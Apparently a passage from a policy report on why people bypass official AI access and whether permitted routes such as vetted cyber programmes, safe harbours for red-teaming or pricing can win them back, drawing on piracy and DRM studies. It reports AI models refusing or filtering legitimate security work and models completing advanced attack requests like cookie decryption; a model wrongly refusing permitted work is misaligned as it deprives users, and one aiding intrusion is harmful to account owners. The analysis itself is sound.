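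NTIA proposed wording for an exemption covering good-faith testing of AI systems for bias, discrimination, infringement or harmful outputs. Researchers would have had to take care to avoid harming anybody and use the results mainly to make AI systems more trustworthy. The exemption would have applied even if the AI company hadn't agreed to the tests, and the U.S. Copyright Office had serious reservations about that part. Earlier exemptions were mostly for people working on their own devices or copies, while these researchers would be using a company's servers without permission and adding to its computing costs.

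As a smaller step, NTIA also suggested reading the existing security exemption to cover some of this research. Perlmutter declined, partly because nobody had formally asked her to expand the exemption. It also requires a lawfully acquired device or the system operator's permission, so it wouldn't help someone testing a chatbot against the operator's wishes.

AI companies could solve much of the problem without a new law. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and more than 20 other researchers asked the companies to promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and report what they find responsibly (a legal safe harbour), and not to close those people's accounts for it (a technical safe harbour).

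The promise about accounts is harder to make, because a person who wants help with a weapon can also claim to be a researcher. If a provider had to leave that person's account open while it investigated, it would give up its most effective sanction just when it might need it. A provider can reduce this risk by approving researchers in advance, as Anthropic does for security professionals who want looser filters. But a company that chooses its own testers may leave out its harshest critics. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting an independent body choose the testers, or giving researchers a fair way to appeal a ban.

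The promise about accounts would probably also do more good. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that a legal safe harbour wouldn't prevent suspensions, and Perlmutter quoted them on this when she refused the exemption. Southen, for example, needed a working Midjourney account far more than protection from Section 1201.

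## Does offering a permitted route work better than blocking?

A permitted route usually wins back some of the people who get around a restriction, but often fewer than its supporters hope. In the best experiment on film piracy, people who received a lawful service for free were as likely as before to use pirate software. Blocking has raised lawful sales, so the two approaches probably work best together. An AI provider can win over users who object to its prices or to mistaken refusals, but it can't offer a permitted route to someone who wants ransomware.

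### Do pirates come back for a better shop?

Gabe Newell, whose company Valve runs the games shop Steam, said in 2011 that piracy was "almost always a service problem and not a pricing problem". A pirated film is free, but it takes time to find and may contain malware, so a lawful shop can compete by being quicker and safer. On this view, most people will pay a fair price for a good product, and sellers cause much of the piracy by withholding their work or making it awkward to use.

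Researchers got a chance to test this when the American broadcaster NBC withdrew its programmes from Apple's iTunes shop in December 2007, after an argument about prices, and brought them back the following September. Techdirt's *Why Did NBC Make Life Harder For People Who Want To Buy* (2007) predicted that the withdrawal would drive some paying customers to piracy.

Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues (2010), in *Converting Pirates Without Cannibalizing Purchasers*, compared piracy of NBC's programmes with that of other networks' programmes around both dates. After the withdrawal, piracy of NBC's programmes rose by 11.4 percent relative to the others, or about 48,000 extra downloads a day, roughly twice the number of copies iTunes had been selling. Customers who turned to piracy presumably downloaded more episodes than they used to buy, since each extra one was free.

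Piracy fell by less when the programmes returned, and the fall was too small to distinguish from chance. Some people may have kept pirating once they had learned how. If so, a company that closes a permitted route can't count on getting its customers back by reopening it.

Studios were also wary of selling online because DVD shops objected. Danaher and colleagues cite press reports that Walmart, which made about 40 percent of studios' DVD sales, returned cases of discs to Disney after Disney made a deal with iTunes. But NBC's DVD sales on Amazon didn't change when its programmes left iTunes or when they returned, at least in the short run.

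Streaming has had similar effects. Piracy of ABC's programmes fell after the network put them on the streaming site Hulu in 2009. The economists Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel found that Spotify reduced both music piracy and paid downloads, and that the gains and losses roughly cancelled out for record companies.

In a randomised experiment published in 2018 by Miguel Godinho de Matos, Pedro Ferreira and Michael D. Smith, a telecoms company gave 45 days of free films and television to some households that had used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system popular with pirates. On average, these households were no less likely to use BitTorrent than those that got nothing, but households whose tastes matched the films on offer were 18 percent less likely to use it. The researchers estimated that the households would pay at most $3.25 a month for a catalogue as large as Netflix's in the United States.

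Newell's argument therefore seems to hold for some pirates but not for many others. The experiment covered only people who already knew how to pirate, whereas NBC's withdrawal affected paying customers. It is probably easier to keep a customer than to win one back.

Enforcement has also increased legal sales. Digital music sales in France rose by an estimated 22 to 25 percent once people had heard about a law that punished repeat pirates. Digital film revenue rose by 6 to 10 percent after American authorities shut down Megaupload, a popular file-hosting site, in 2012. In both cases people could already buy the music or films legally online, and enforcement gave them a reason to do so.

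### What locks cost the people who paid

In 2005 the record company Sony BMG sold millions of music CDs containing copy-protection software called XCP. When a customer played one on a Windows computer, the disc installed XCP, which hid itself from the operating system, as a rootkit does. XCP also hid any other file whose name began with the same few characters as its own files' names, and within weeks criminals were using this to conceal malware.

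Mark Russinovich, a security researcher, found XCP on his own computer and published his findings on 31 October. Sony BMG offered a program to remove it, but that program opened another security hole. People who had downloaded the same albums illegally had neither problem. Sony BMG then recalled about 4.7 million discs, including around 2.1 million that customers had already bought, and settled several lawsuits.

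The big record companies stopped using DRM on downloads at different times between 2007 and 2009. *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* (Zhang, 2014) could therefore compare albums that had just lost DRM with albums that still had it. The sample contained 5,864 albums by 634 artists, according to Boing Boing's *Study shows removing DRM increased music sales*.

Digital sales rose by 10 percent on average after DRM was removed. TorrentFreak's *What Piracy?* reports, from an early version of the research, that sales of less popular albums rose by 30 percent. Older albums that had sold fewer than 25,000 copies gained 41 percent, and the top sellers gained nothing. This is probably because sharing helped people discover obscure music, while most people already knew about the hits.

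DRM may not explain all of the difference, because other things were changing at the same time. Apple, for example, first sold EMI's unlocked songs with better sound and at a higher price. Zhang also measured sales rather than piracy. But the pattern is consistent with the evidence on Denuvo, which seems to be most valuable for big games in their first weeks. DRM on an old or little-known work has much less to protect and may put off people who would have bought it.

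### Paying to get past an ad blocker

Since 2011, Eyeo's ad blocker, Adblock Plus, has let through what the company calls Acceptable Ads, unless the user switches this off. The ads have to carry a label, stay within size limits and not interrupt the text. Most websites can join for free, but a company that gains more than 10 million ad views a month from the programme pays Eyeo a fee, normally 30 percent of the extra revenue.

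Under this arrangement, readers avoid the most irritating ads, publishers earn money from people who would otherwise have seen no ads, and Eyeo can pay its programmers.

The main objection is that Eyeo charges to let ads through its own ad blocker. Randall Rothenberg, then head of the US trade body for online advertising, called ad blocking an extortionist scheme. A Cologne court ruled in 2016 that the paid exceptions were unlawful, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned that decision in 2018. Eyeo handed the rules on ads to an independent committee in 2017, though it still collects the fees.

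Some users dislike the compromise too, and they can switch to uBlock Origin, which makes no such exceptions. The quality of the allowed ads may justify their dislike, since an ad can meet every rule about size and position and still be a scam. In 2025, researchers at New York University reported that people using Adblock Plus with Acceptable Ads saw 13.6 percent more problematic ads, such as misleading ones, than people with no blocker.

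An AI company could face Rothenberg's objection if it blocked outside harnesses and then charged to let them back in. It would have to answer that the agents cost more to serve, as Anthropic has argued with some justification.

### Why people avoid official access to AI

| Reason | Can a permitted route help? |
|---|---|
| Price | Yes, if the provider will accept less money |
| Region | Only if the provider or a government changes the rule |
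| Privacy | Partly, but vetted programmes tend to require more data |
| Mistaken refusals | Often, for people who can prove who they are |
| A forbidden purpose | No |

Price is the easiest to deal with. Anthropic planned to give subscribers a separate credit for outside tools, but the plan never took effect. OpenAI has gone further for organisations that need cyber defence, with priority for those such as water utilities and community banks. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promises them $1 billion in subsidised access to OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, training and support, which the company aims to see used within six months. A reseller who pays with stolen cards can undercut almost any official price, but fewer people will risk buying from one if the official price is reasonable.

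Regional restrictions are a harder case because the people they affect may want nothing that the content rules forbid. Many of the academics who used the shadow APIs in Zhang, Jiang and colleagues' audit worked in places the providers don't serve. A lower price or a better filter wouldn't help them, but they can lawfully use an open-weight model, a permitted route from a different company.

Vetting often conflicts with privacy. In April 2026, *Cyber Use Case*, the application form for Anthropic's security programme, excluded organisations whose contracts stopped Anthropic from storing their data. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) says professionals in the programme accept closer monitoring in return for fewer filters. Anthropic now makes some exceptions and plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. People who want nobody else to see their prompts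 still have to run a model themselves.

### Who gets fewer restrictions

Vetted access is the main permitted route for people whose legitimate work the filters block. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (6 October 2026) describes an enlarged security programme that gives approved users looser filters at three levels. OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, added two levels in August.

| Level | Who can apply | Extra work it allows |
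|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Organisations and individual researchers | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations only | Attacking systems with the owner's permission |
| Anthropic, Specialized | A small group that Anthropic vets with the US government | Testing power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Finding flaws, analysing malware, checking fixes |
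| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved individuals and organisations | Developing exploits, using specially trained models |

According to Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program*, applicants must verify their identity, describe their security work and confirm that they have certain security controls. Anthropic considers whether it can establish what an organisation does, whether somebody could pass on the model's abilities, and whether a government could force the organisation to hand over access. It aims to reply within seven business days.

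Both companies also try to prevent the theft of approved accounts. Since 1 September, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak members to use hardware security keys, small devices that a thief would have to steal physically. Members at Anthropic's Defense level have until 15 December to adopt a phishing-resistant login method and stop using API keys. Until then, their API keys expire every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key works.

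Anthropic doesn't seem to have published how many people it has admitted in total. Project Glasswing, the earlier programme for Claude Mythos, grew from about 50 organisations in April to roughly 200 in June (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). OpenAI said in September that thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak. The 2,000 isn't directly comparable with Glasswing's 200, because a workspace may be only part of an organisation.

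Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July. Anthropic thinks the true number is several times higher because its survey covered only some of the partners. This is good evidence that access helps defenders, but nobody seems to have measured whether it reduces the use of proxies or jailbreaks.

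Vetted access for biologists is less developed. In August 2025, OpenAI announced a programme that gives approved life-science institutions a version of GPT-5 with fewer restrictions on biology. OpenAI considers each institution's intended use, safety oversight and laboratory security, and it still blocks help with weapons. Anthropic also exempts some vetted customers from its biology filters. Neither company appears to have said how many biologists it has approved.

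### What approval changes

A member's experience depends heavily on their level. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of how often different models completed advanced requests, such as requests for ways to bypass a login.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public version | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
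| GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier specialist model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue removes OpenAI's filters but not the model's trained refusals, so it attempted this kind of work hardly more often than the public version did. The tasks in the test were deliberately beyond what Blue is meant for, and Blue may help a good deal with ordinary defence. But a researcher who needs the harder tasks and gets only Blue will see little improvement. Vetted researchers complained of persistent refusals even with the earlier specialist model.

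In one of OpenAI's examples, someone asked for a program that bypasses the Mac's password store and decrypts Chrome's cookies, which can keep a person logged in to websites. GPT-5.6-Cyber helped, and the other versions refused. Someone breaking into online accounts could send the same request, so OpenAI is relying almost entirely on having given the right people access.

There is some reason to trust professionals more than strangers. *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier, 2026) argues that murderous doctors are rare because the long training that teaches someone how to poison people also instils an ethical code. But many good security researchers taught themselves and have no employer to vouch for them. Checking someone's job is easier than checking their character, and it will favour people with conventional careers.

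### Complaints from outside, and risks from inside

Getting approved can be quick. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes how Claude Code blocked his work and Anthropic approved him for dual-use activities a few days after he applied. Other people may not realise they need approval. Van de Meer (2026), a German blogger who writes about server administration, applied after a filter interrupted his session. He points out in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* that the filters also scan files and search results, so a user may trigger one with text he never saw.

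Matt Suiche, a security veteran, complained in TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) that just asking for secure code got users moved to a weaker model. Vetting is a poor remedy for this problem because programmers who want secure code but aren't security professionals have no obvious reason to join a security programme. Anthropic would help them more by making the filter more accurate.

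Some professionals can't get full access even if they apply. Independent researchers can't get Anthropic's two higher levels. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police, whereas OpenAI counts defence and law-enforcement organisations among its members. A security company can't yet use its Anthropic approval for a scanner that its customers operate, though it can apply to do the work for them and deliver a report.

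Governments can also close a permitted route. When the June export order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos, defenders who had followed the rules lost access too. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, said in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that the government had set a precedent against defensive research with American models. *The safety penalty*, from Cisco's security research arm, Talos, advises organisations to track how often hosted models refuse their requests and to plan for greater independence. Defenders who follow that advice may move some work to open-weight models and, like some of NBC's viewers, may not come back.

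OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to have disclosed a case of an approved member deliberately using their access for crime. That is mildly reassuring, but the programmes are new, and a careful criminal would try to make his work look like authorised testing. In the nearest known case, Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that a few outsiders from a private online forum had got into Claude Mythos through a contractor's access, apparently without using it to attack anyone. Every new member adds an account that someone could steal or borrow.

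### The people a permitted route can't help

Approval doesn't lift every block. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), a September email to a new member, lists developing ransomware, stealing data in bulk and building command-and-control systems as still prohibited. Attackers use command-and-control systems to direct computers they have broken into. Professional testers sometimes imitate attackers, so the ban on building these systems probably blocked some honest people too, but hardly anyone has a legitimate need for working ransomware.

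A permitted route can still make people who want help with crimes easier to find. Suppose a proxy has 10,000 customers, of whom 9,900 want a lower price or fewer mistaken refusals and 100 want help with crimes. If the provider wins over 90 percent of the first group, 990 of them stay with the proxy alongside the 100 criminals. The criminals' share rises from 1 percent to about 9 percent, so an investigator examining the proxy's traffic has far less innocent material to search through. The proxy also loses 89 percent of its customers, and perhaps most of its income.

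All 100 criminals still use the proxy, though, and it may keep running on much less money because the relay software is free. The number of honest users will also fall less than in this example if most of them are in countries the provider won't serve.
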